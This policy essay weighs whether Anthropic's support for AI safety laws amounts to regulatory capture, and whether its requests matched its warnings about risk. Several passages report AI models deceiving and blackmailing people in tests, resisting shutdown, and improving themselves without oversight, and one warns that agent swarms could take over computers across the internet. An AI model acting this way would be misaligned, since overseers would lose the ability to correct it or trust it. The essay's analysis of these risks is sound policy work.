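Stigler was willing to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference because nearly every regulation leaves some firms better off than others. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters. Scholars later blamed the existing stations, which benefited from having fewer competitors. Carpenter and Moss report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted this decision.

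*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition. It requires a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, but the industry need not have intended the harm. If a company sincerely campaigned for a bad rule and got it, the result could be capture under this definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's.

Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and most worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones. The interviews predate Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047, so they are evidence about the industry in general, not about Anthropic's campaigns.

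### Lobbying, rivals' costs and mixed alliances

A company can lobby hard without achieving regulatory capture, because legislators may refuse its request or the rule it wants may be good for the public. Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement desirable because officials need technical knowledge that companies have.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from an expense that it has to pay too, as long as the expense falls harder on its smaller competitors. Suppose a product standard adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit and $2 to the dominant firm's. If the small firms cut production and the market price rises by $6, the dominant firm earns $4 more on each unit. The strategy works if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. Unlike a price war, it doesn't require a period of losses,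 and a mandatory standard may cost its sponsor almost nothing.

Firms can raise rivals' costs without the government's help, for example through exclusive contracts with distributors. Raising rivals' costs becomes a form of capture when a firm does it through regulation and leaves the public worse off.

Sincere and self-interested people can also support the same law. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), gave the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. Anthropic could have both kinds of motive. Unlike the bootleggers, who are not bound by the closing laws, Anthropic has to obey SB 53.

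### Whether Anthropic exaggerates the risks

Sacks's charge combines four claims:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the risks of AI.
2. The resulting fear leads legislators to pass rules they would not otherwise have passed.
3. Those rules cost Anthropic's rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
4. The public is worse off.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering, so his version of the regulatory capture charge depends on the claim that Anthropic exaggerates the risks. Regulatory capture in general doesn't require exaggeration, since a company could capture regulation while describing the risks accurately.

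An internal message in which an executive doubted Anthropic's public warnings would be strong evidence that the company exaggerated them, but no such message appears to have become public. Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in have supported Anthropic's warnings about cyberattacks. Its warnings about biological weapons and loss of control may prove wrong, but that alone would not show they were dishonest.

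Warnings about danger may also help sales. When a developer says that its model can find vulnerabilities in every major operating system, customers learn that the model is very capable as well as dangerous. Government agencies became more eager to use Anthropic's tools after it announced Mythos. But the company gave up sales by releasing Mythos to only a few customers, and in June 2026 export restrictions forced it to withdraw models, probably in part because officials were worried about the models' capabilities. Such warnings are therefore a risky way to advertise, because the company cannot control whether governments respond by buying its models or restricting them.

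### Whether fear produced the rules

Legislators and advocacy groups wrote the main state bills, and Anthropic usually supported them late. That record fits poorly with the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires that industry action explain an appreciable part of the policy.

A better version of the claim is that Anthropic influenced what legislators worried about before they wrote any bills. Experts mentioned this kind of agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, and direct advocacy in 13. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology policy is vulnerable to agenda-setting because legislators who hurry to address a perceived threat know they lack expertise, so they turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

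Anthropic has had this kind of influence at least since Mythos. Much of the early information about the model came from the company, and Amodei used it in June 2026 to argue for federal rules that Anthropic had proposed. But SB 53 and RAISE were already law when Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model cannot be the reason they passed. Academic researchers, safety groups and voters were also asking for rules, which makes the company's share of the influence very hard to isolate.

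### What the rules cost each company

SB 53 imposes no duties on most start-ups, because it applies only to companies that themselves train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The table gives estimates of what compliance might cost four companies. The annual costs are assumptions. A cost of $300,000 would pay for one senior specialist, and $5 million would pay for a team of about sixteen. Anthropic's revenue figure is the $7 billion annual rate that Amodei gave in his October 2025 statement.

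| Company | Duties under SB 53 | Assumed annual cost | Cost as a share of revenue | One maximum fine as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue that builds on another developer's model | None | Nothing | None | No fine |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains its own frontier model | Basic facts about each model, and incident reports | $300,000 | 0.6 percent | No fine under the penalty section |
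| Developer with just over $500 million in revenue | All | $5 million | 1 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Anthropic | All | $5 million | 0.07 percent | 0.014 percent |

A start-up that trains its own frontier model would spend far more on computing than on compliance. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at a realistic 40 percent of that speed. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $139 million, and a year's compliance would add about 0.2 percent to that.

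A maximum fine of $1 million equals about 75 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the October 2025 rate, and the company has grown since. Such a fine would not hurt a large rival much either.

As a share of revenue, compliance costs the developer just above the threshold 14 times as much as it costs Anthropic. This is the best evidence for Sacks's claim about rivals, but it concerns a few well-funded developers, not start-ups in general. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has noticed the same pattern elsewhere. Large drug companies can afford safety trials more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks closed after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed costly rules meant to make banking safer.

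The gap grows under the stricter rules that Anthropic supported in 2026. The Massachusetts proposal would require three outside evaluations a year, which at $5 million each would raise the total cost to $20 million. That is 4 percent of revenue for the smaller developer and 0.3 percent for Anthropic. Google and Meta, which earn much more than Anthropic, could bear these costs even more easily. The rules would therefore give Anthropic an advantage over smaller frontier developers but not over its largest competitors.

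SB 53 is a poor way to raise rivals' costs because each developer writes its own safety framework. Anthropic complies cheaply because it already published most of what the law requires, but a rival can also comply cheaply by promising little, as xAI did with its short framework. The costs are also mostly fixed, so they do not rise with each new customer. In Salop and Scheffman's model, rivals cut production because each additional unit costs them more. A fixed cost helps the dominant firm mainly by driving out competitors or deterring new ones, and SB 53's costs are probably too small for that.

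Opposition from other companies is limited evidence against the charge that Anthropic sought regulatory capture. Trade associations fought SB 53, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. This makes it unlikely that the industry as a whole obtained the law for its own benefit, but rivals would also oppose a law that one competitor had designed to hurt them.

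### Whether the exemptions will last

Legislators could lower the thresholds later, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework used a lower compute threshold than California's. As chips become cheaper, more start-ups will also be able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the financial test in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of them.

Small companies have mostly done well in this legislation so far. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold before passing it, and the federal draft of June 2026 added one even for the basic duties on frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. This fits Stigler's observation that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

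New York and Illinois copied much of California's SB 53. New York added a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added outside audits. Each addition raises the fixed cost of compliance, but all three states impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks's claim that state laws harm start-ups therefore depends on future laws that drop this threshold, not on the laws Anthropic has supported so far.

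### Whether the public loses

Even if Anthropic gains an advantage from a law, the public may still be better off with the law than without it. Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's ordinary costs, and whatever the public loses because of industry influence, from its benefits. If a regulation has $100 million in benefits and $60 million in ordinary costs, and industry influence costs the public another $30 million, the regulation is still worth $10 million, and they call the capture weak. If influence costs $50 million, the regulation does $10 million more harm than good, and the capture is strong. Weak capture is a reason to improve a regulation, while strong capture can justify abolishing or replacing it.

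A modest reduction in risk would be enough to justify SB 53's direct costs. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, the total would be $50 million a year. Preventing one disaster with $1 billion in damage every 20 years would cover that. Nobody has shown that publishing safety frameworks reduces risk by this amount, but the evidence also doesn't show that the public loses overall, as Sacks's charge requires.

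The answer could change if officials gain more power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies can capture a central AI regulator without corrupting anyone. It also predicts pressure from established groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry. SB 53 leaves little to capture, because officials cannot approve or refuse a model under it. The blocking powers in Anthropic's June 2026 framework come closer to the control over market entry that concerned Stigler. But they would apply only to the largest developers, so Anthropic would be among the first companies at risk if officials misused them.

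### Capture through weak federal rules

Safety advocates make almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic has tried to replace stronger rules with weaker ones.

| | Charge from Sacks and his allies | Charge from safety advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is wrong with the rules | They burden smaller rivals | They demand too little of large developers |
| What Anthropic would gain | Less competition | Fewer duties and less exposure to state action |
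| Main example | SB 53 | The draft federal bill of October 2026 |
| Did it become law? | Yes | No |
| Weakest point | Rivals can comply cheaply, and most start-ups are exempt | Anthropic may have had other reasons for the draft |

Carpenter and Moss call the use of influence to weaken regulation corrosive capture, and they think it is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described. They give federal preemption as an example. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had similar concerns, and mentioned industry efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds.

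Anthropic's October draft meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The company's June framework is a reasonable standard for the public interest here, because it set out what Anthropic thought a good federal law should contain. The draft fell short of that standard. It dropped the suggested licensing of evaluators and made it harder for the government to stop a model, while still displacing state laws. Anthropic also acted deliberately, because it circulated the draft in Congress.

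But Congress did not pass the draft, so it did not change federal policy and was at most an attempt at capture. The same conclusion follows from Wei and colleagues' definition, which also requires a policy outcome.

The draft's effect on the public, had Congress passed it, depends on what it is compared with. It would have added testing, disclosure and outside evaluation to existing federal law, but it would also have displaced state laws, removing some of their protections while adding others. Carpenter and Moss normally compare a captured regulation with no regulation. That comparison would make a preemptive bill look better than it should, because state laws would remain in force if Congress did nothing.

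Intent is the hardest part to establish. Safety advocates whom Mowshowitz quoted all criticised the draft but disagreed about the intent behind it. One thought the draft came from a culture whose priority was to stop the government getting in the way of making money. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could halt its work at will. That fear could explain the role the draft gave judges, but not the self-certified evaluators or the bar on stricter state rules, both of which would have reduced developers' costs.

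Anthony Cimino said that a safety law needed preemption to win enough votes. Anthropic's later acceptance of stricter state rules is consistent with this, because the Democrats' victory in November made conceding preemption less necessary. It is also consistent with Anthropic having retreated because the leak embarrassed it.

If Anthropic wanted to turn its existing practices into law, that could explain both SB 53 and the October draft. Such a law would force less careful developers to catch up with Anthropic, and preemption would stop states from requiring Anthropic to do more. But that motive doesn't easily explain why the company also supported frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts and suggested that an agency might block models, including its own.

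The corrosive form of the charge applies to other companies too. OpenAI supported the Illinois liability shield, and trade associations welcomed the late amendments to SB 53. Companies can also use accusations of capture to resist regulation, a tactic that an essay on the forum LessWrong calls *Reverse Regulatory Capture*. Wei and colleagues likewise doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations that serve the accuser's interests. Sacks came to government from venture capital, so he may have had a similar interest in preventing regulation. That is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false.

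### How to tell sincerity from self-interest

Anthropic's leaders may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and also want their company to succeed. They may even see the company's success as necessary for preventing a catastrophe, since a failing company would have little influence over how others build AI. This makes it easy for them to believe that whatever helps Anthropic also helps the public. Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent is hard to apply to people who sincerely believe this, because they would not knowingly be working against the public interest.

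Support for a safety rule is better evidence of a company's sincerity when the rule would reduce its profits. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere company would have endorsed SB 53 with a probability of 90 percent, and a purely self-interested one in Anthropic's position with a probability of 70 percent, because the law cost it so little. Someone who began with even odds that Anthropic was sincere should then raise that chance to only 56 percent after the endorsement. If the probabilities for backing the Massachusetts evaluations were 60 and 20 percent, the same person would move from even odds to 75 percent.

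Anthropic lost its military contracts because it would not drop restrictions on how the Pentagon used Claude. It had earlier turned down requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service because it did not allow domestic surveillance, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025). These decisions show that the company does not always put revenue first, but they are weaker evidence of its motives on safety legislation, because they concern how customers use Claude and not how the law treats developers.

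A company's private requests are also revealing, because they earn it less public approval. The October draft counts against Anthropic for this reason. The drafts and comments that the company sent to legislators on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would be useful further evidence. The case for capture would become much stronger if they showed Anthropic asking for lower penalties or fewer audits while praising the bills in public, and weaker if they showed it asking for stricter duties on companies of its own size.

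The FRONTIER Act may soon provide another test in Congress. Its most expensive duty, to have a licensed verifier judge whether safeguards are adequate, applies only to the very largest developers. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would prefer to extend that duty to them, while one that wanted weak rules would try to remove the licence or the judgment of adequacy. If Anthropic supported the duty as written, it would be exposing itself to costs that its smaller competitors would not have to pay.

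## Whether the policy requests match the warnings about risk

A company can believe its own warnings and still ask for rules too weak to deal with them. Critics accused Anthropic of this after its draft bill leaked. The accusation involves four kinds of consistency, and each needs different evidence:

- over time, meaning that the company's requests change when the evidence does and its account of them stays the same;
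- between the size of the risk it describes and the strength of the rule it requests;
- between what it requests in public and in private;
- between what it asks of others and what it does itself.

A company can be consistent in one way but not another. If it had warned of disaster for years and always asked for the same mild rule, it would be consistent over time, but its requests would be too weak for its warnings.

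### Warnings and requests by date

Amodei has sometimes given rough personal estimates of the danger from AI. On a podcast in October 2023, he estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. At an Axios conference in September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would go "really, really badly".

The other warnings in the table come from Anthropic's October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation* and from four essays by Amodei, including *The Adolescence of Technology* and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One comes from a post by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, Anthropic's head of internal research, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) quoted.

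| Date | Warning | Request at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2024 | The time for preventing risks in advance is "closing fast" | Government action within eighteen months: published safety policies, a way to verify them and incentives to make them effective |
| September 2025 | A 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly | SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure |
| 26 January 2026 | AI may be one or two years from building its successors by itself | "Limited rules" until there is evidence for stronger ones |
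| 4 June 2026 | AI may soon improve itself without human oversight | An option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development |
| 10 June 2026 | Biological risks may soon follow cyber risks, with serious risks from autonomous AI not far behind | Mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or deter dangerous releases |
| September 2026 | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Evaluators inside every frontier company, and coordination on the pace of development |
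| 30 November 2026 | Developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely | Five principles for federal law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself |

Amodei's estimate hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so it does not explain why the company asked for so much more in 2026. He says the risks became clearer. In his November essay, he also rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, because people can change the odds of disaster by how they build and govern it. This is consistent with his 25 percent estimate if the estimate reflects what he expects people to do. His view that people can change the odds also gives him a reason to seek strong laws, which are one way to change what people do.

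### When the eighteen months ran out

In October 2024, Anthropic called for government action by the end of April 2026. It wanted large developers to publish safety policies like its own and risk evaluations of each new generation of models, with some way to check that these statements were accurate. It warned that transparency alone was not enough, because companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Regulators might therefore have to specify which threats a policy must address or what standards it must meet. A milder option was for governments to compare policies and hold the companies with the worst ones to account.

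Congress had passed no such law by the deadline, though the White House had published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. The states had done more. California's SB 53 was in force, and New York's governor had signed RAISE. Anthropic had said in 2024 that state laws could serve as a backstop, so its call had partly succeeded. But neither state required an outside audit or set a standard that a developer's safety policy had to meet.

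Anthropic had also stopped pressing for those parts. Its July 2025 proposal left out audits and relied mainly on publicity to discourage weak policies. The company therefore asked for less in 2025 than in 2024, although its warnings were no milder. In a January 2026 essay, three months before the deadline, Amodei still recommended limited rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings, but the essay's general advice to legislators was cautious.

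Anthropic proposed binding federal tests on 10 June, 41 days after the eighteen-month deadline. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI by making the tests mandatory. His essay that day did not mention the deadline, but he worried that governments were at least a year behind the technology.

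Anthropic's forecasts in the 2024 post have held up fairly well. The company recalled warning in 2023 that models might pose real cyber and weapons risks within two to three years. Mythos appeared about two and a half years after that warning, though the evidence on weapons remains weaker. The 2024 post also predicted that delay could produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". Six weeks after the deadline, the Commerce Department used export controls against one of Anthropic's models. Because these forecasts were fairly accurate, the timing of the requests is harder to defend. A company that expected the danger by 2026 could have had a proposal for binding rules ready before the deadline.

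### Two accounts of the same request

In his June essay, Amodei gives two explanations for why Anthropic had asked only for transparency. He says the company concluded that transparency was "the right approach at that time" because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He also says that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

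Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different things about the 2025 requests. If transparency was the best policy available, SB 53 was about as strong as it should have been. If transparency was only the most that legislators would accept, Anthropic was publicly praising a law it considered too weak. A legislator who read Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 would have found the first explanation but not the second.

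Anthropic's account of its position on preemption has a similar problem. After the leak, Anthony Cimino said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". In its October 2024 post, the company set no such condition, writing only that federal regulation "could also serve to pre-empt state regulation". It first spelled out the condition in June 2026. Changing position was reasonable as models improved, but Cimino described the position as older than the public record shows.

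### Whether the rules reach the danger

It is more useful to ask whether the rules Anthropic requested would address the dangers it described than to ask how large those dangers are. A large risk does not by itself justify a particular strict rule, because the rule may do nothing about that risk.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre around 2027. He thought they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He thought AI systems would not necessarily seek power and that the odds of avoiding disaster were good. But he argued that training methods are imprecise, that models had already deceived and blackmailed people in tests, and that a dangerous tendency might not show up until after testing. He also described a feedback loop in which AI writes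 the code that produces better AI.

Much of this danger would arise inside a company, before it released anything. The laws Anthropic supported in 2025 hardly address that danger. SB 53 cannot stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one, and the blocking power in the June framework applied mainly to releases. Only the October draft would have let a court halt internal use.

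The legislative framework Anthropic published on 10 June also had no way to slow the industry as a whole. Six days earlier, Clark and Favaro had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They did not ask anyone to use that option yet, so SiliconANGLE's headline, which described a call for a global pause, was too strong. They acknowledged that a pause would need something like the nuclear arms treaties, and that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Congress could not have created a worldwide pause alone, but it could have required developers to report their largest training runs, which inspectors would need to know about to verify any later agreement.

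By September, the warnings had become too urgent for the June framework's timetable. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if Congress had enacted the framework on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, developers would have had until July to start working with an outside evaluator.

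The November principles fit the warnings much better. They would require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and let governments influence the pace of the whole industry. But Amodei called them an early outline. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported the calls for risk assessments, testing and audits but doubted they would have much force. He asked who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough, since a company could evade the requirement by writing a report that satisfied only its wording.

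### The defences and the objections to them

Amodei argued in January that government rules can destroy economic value and impose obligations on people who doubt the risks, and that "there is some chance" these people are right. He wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before legislators took much more drastic action.

This argument depends on legislators acting soon after the evidence appears, and Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years. If decisive evidence appeared in January 2027 and Congress took two years to respond, the law would arrive in January 2029, at least a year after the point at which he thought AI might be building its successors alone. Legislators can also handle uncertainty by writing rules that apply only if a danger appears. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way from the start, requiring stronger safeguards only when a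 model reached a stated level of capability. A similar law would impose little burden if the sceptics were right.

Amodei supports Anthropic's usual argument against early rules by citing the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic also worried in 2024 that the public would be less supportive of useful rules if it came to associate safety rules with pointless burdens. In January 2026, Amodei blamed extreme demands made in 2023 and 2024 for a political backlash against concern about AI risk.

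The dilemma is also a reason not to wait. The usual remedy for a rule that may go out of date is to let an agency revise it, as Anthropic suggested for SB 53. But Anthropic's October draft gave the Commerce Department almost no power to revise the rules, even though Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year, as Hashim noted.

Even a perfect bill protects nobody unless it passes. In 2024, Anthropic said that it was not attached to any one approach and wanted a proposal that enough people could support. The response to Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to win that support. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

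But a leading developer's requests also affect what is feasible. Amodei's demand had seemed unrealistic, yet Alberto noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support soon after the essay appeared. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Anthropic could also have said in 2025 what it thought the risk required and, separately, what it would accept for now. Legislators could then have compromised without mistaking the compromise for expert advice.

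A government needs people and institutions that can judge frontier models before it can sensibly block one. An inexperienced agency might stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Anthropic raised concerns about expertise at California's proposed agency in 2024 and among outside evaluators in 2026.

However, governments usually build this capacity by giving an agency a job and a budget. Anthropic asked California to abolish the Frontier Model Division before it could hire anyone, instead of asking for a small agency with limited powers at first. The October draft also left out the licensing system that would have helped a competent evaluation industry develop. Of the four defences, this one fits Anthropic's record least well. The main evidence for it is Anthropic's support for outside audits and evaluations in Illinois and Massachusetts, because paying clients would give evaluators a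 reason to hire and train staff.

### A weak law now or a strong law later

The argument about feasibility depends on what happens after a bill passes or fails. Suppose a strong law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but has only a 10 percent chance of passing this year, giving it an expected benefit of 0.2 points. A weak law would cut the risk by 0.5 points and has a 60 percent chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 0.3 points. A company that can back only one should choose the weak law.

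Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Congress will pass the strong law in a later year, unless the weak law has already passed and blocked it. The weak law might block the strong law by overriding stricter state laws or by leading Congress to believe the problem has been dealt with.

If the company backs the strong law, the 10 percent chance that it passes now is worth 0.2 points. If it fails, which is 90 percent likely, a 20 percent chance of success later adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36 points, for a total of 0.56. If the company backs the weak law, it gets the original 0.3 points. The later chance remains only in the 40 percent of cases where the weak law fails, and adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.16 points. The total is 0.46, so the strong law is now the better choice.

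| Chance of a strong law later | Back the strong law now | Back a weak law that blocks a later one | Back a weak law that Congress can strengthen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 percent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 percent | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 20 percent | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 40 percent | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

With these numbers, if a weak law would block a stronger one, backing it and holding out break even when the chance of a later strong law is 10 percent. Above that, holding out is better. In the last column, the weak law does not reduce the chance of a later strong one, which would then add the remaining 1.5 points. Backing the weak law is better in that case unless a later strong law is certain.

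State laws can also change the result. If they already cut the risk by 0.3 points and either federal law would replace them, the weak law cuts it by only a further 0.2 points and the strong one by a further 1.7. Multiplying these figures by each law's chance of passing this year gives an expected reduction of 0.12 points for the weak law and 0.17 for the strong one, so the strong law is the better choice even if Congress never returns to the subject.

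These figures are invented, but the comparison shows what the dispute is about. SB 53 belongs in the last column because it left California free to pass stricter laws, and other states soon passed stricter ones, so the feasibility defence works well for it. The October draft is closer to the column for a blocking law because it would have displaced state laws on its main subjects and left later improvements to Congress. Hashim criticised the draft on these grounds, writing that it could close off stronger regulation just as politicians had become receptive to it.

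The midterm elections probably raised the chance of a strong law later. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, and stricter laws may now pass in those states sooner than in Congress. A deal that looked sensible in July could therefore have been a poor one by November. Anthropic was right to respond by moving to a federal floor, because a floor provides the benefit of an early law without blocking stricter state laws.

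### Public and private requests

The October draft is the clearest public evidence of what Anthropic requests in private. Cimino said it left out some ideas because they were too new. That is a fair explanation for omitting pacing, which Amodei had proposed only a month before the leak, but it does not explain omitting evaluator licensing, which Anthropic had suggested in June.

Anthropic asked for less in its private draft than in its public framework, although negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get. If legislators had bargained the draft down, the result would have been even further from what the company said the risk required. Mowshowitz objected that the draft would anchor later negotiations. If the developer best known for its warnings proposes a modest bill, other companies can call anything stronger extreme.

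The FRONTIER Act already had a Republican sponsor and, by Cimino's account, some of the offices Anthropic approached had already been working on AI safety. This weakens one possible explanation for the modest opening proposal, that Anthropic may have hoped to bring reluctant Republican offices into the discussion. Anthropic's public and private requests did differ, but the mismatch concerned one draft, which Anthropic promised to revise once people outside Congress had read it.

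### What Anthropic does itself

Anthropic has long acknowledged that it builds the technology it warns about. It calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a legal and national security publication. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company says, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument depends on powerful AI coming whatever Anthropic does. But Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic helps create the race it cites as its reason for taking part. A law that slowed every developer would weaken the case for racing, so a company making this bet has a particular duty to support one.

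The Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to show how such a law could work. In 2024, Anthropic called policies of this kind a "prototype" for regulation and said it was convinced that companies could comply with them and remain competitive. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

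A company can consistently refuse to act alone and still want a rule that binds everyone. A factory owner may support a law requiring filters on every chimney but decline to buy one while competitors pollute for free. But the revision contradicts what Anthropic said in 2024 about remaining competitive. The revision also made a binding law more urgent, because it showed that even a developer worried about catastrophe would withdraw its promise under competitive pressure. Anthropic published its June framework three and a half months later. In November, Amodei drew the same lesson, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

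Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might take the lead. The promise to stop depends on the company's own judgement, with no stated test. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had not explained why he thought AI could be built safely or how he would notice if he was wrong.

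Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for others. In September, it committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and it has since begun working with them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's reason, that laws take time and companies should set standards in the meantime. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have less access than an employee would, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. According to Gupta, Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model, which probably cost it sales.

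Anthropic gives investors a less reassuring account in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The filing describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also mentions models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

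These statements agree with Anthropic's public warnings, but they are weak evidence of how seriously it takes them. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to include everything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and was otherwise written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

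He reads the prospectus as taking the same position on pacing as on pausing. Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own, but any slowdown must apply across the industry. Outside shareholders could not easily force this choice on the company, since its seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a delay, although it might lose customers and its place at the frontier.

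Mowshowitz also thinks that, in the filing, Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a federal law that would prevent full recursive self-improvement by any developer. Anthropic can hold both positions, because a law that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping. Without such a law, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep automating its own research, and it has already dropped the promise that would most clearly have required it to stop.
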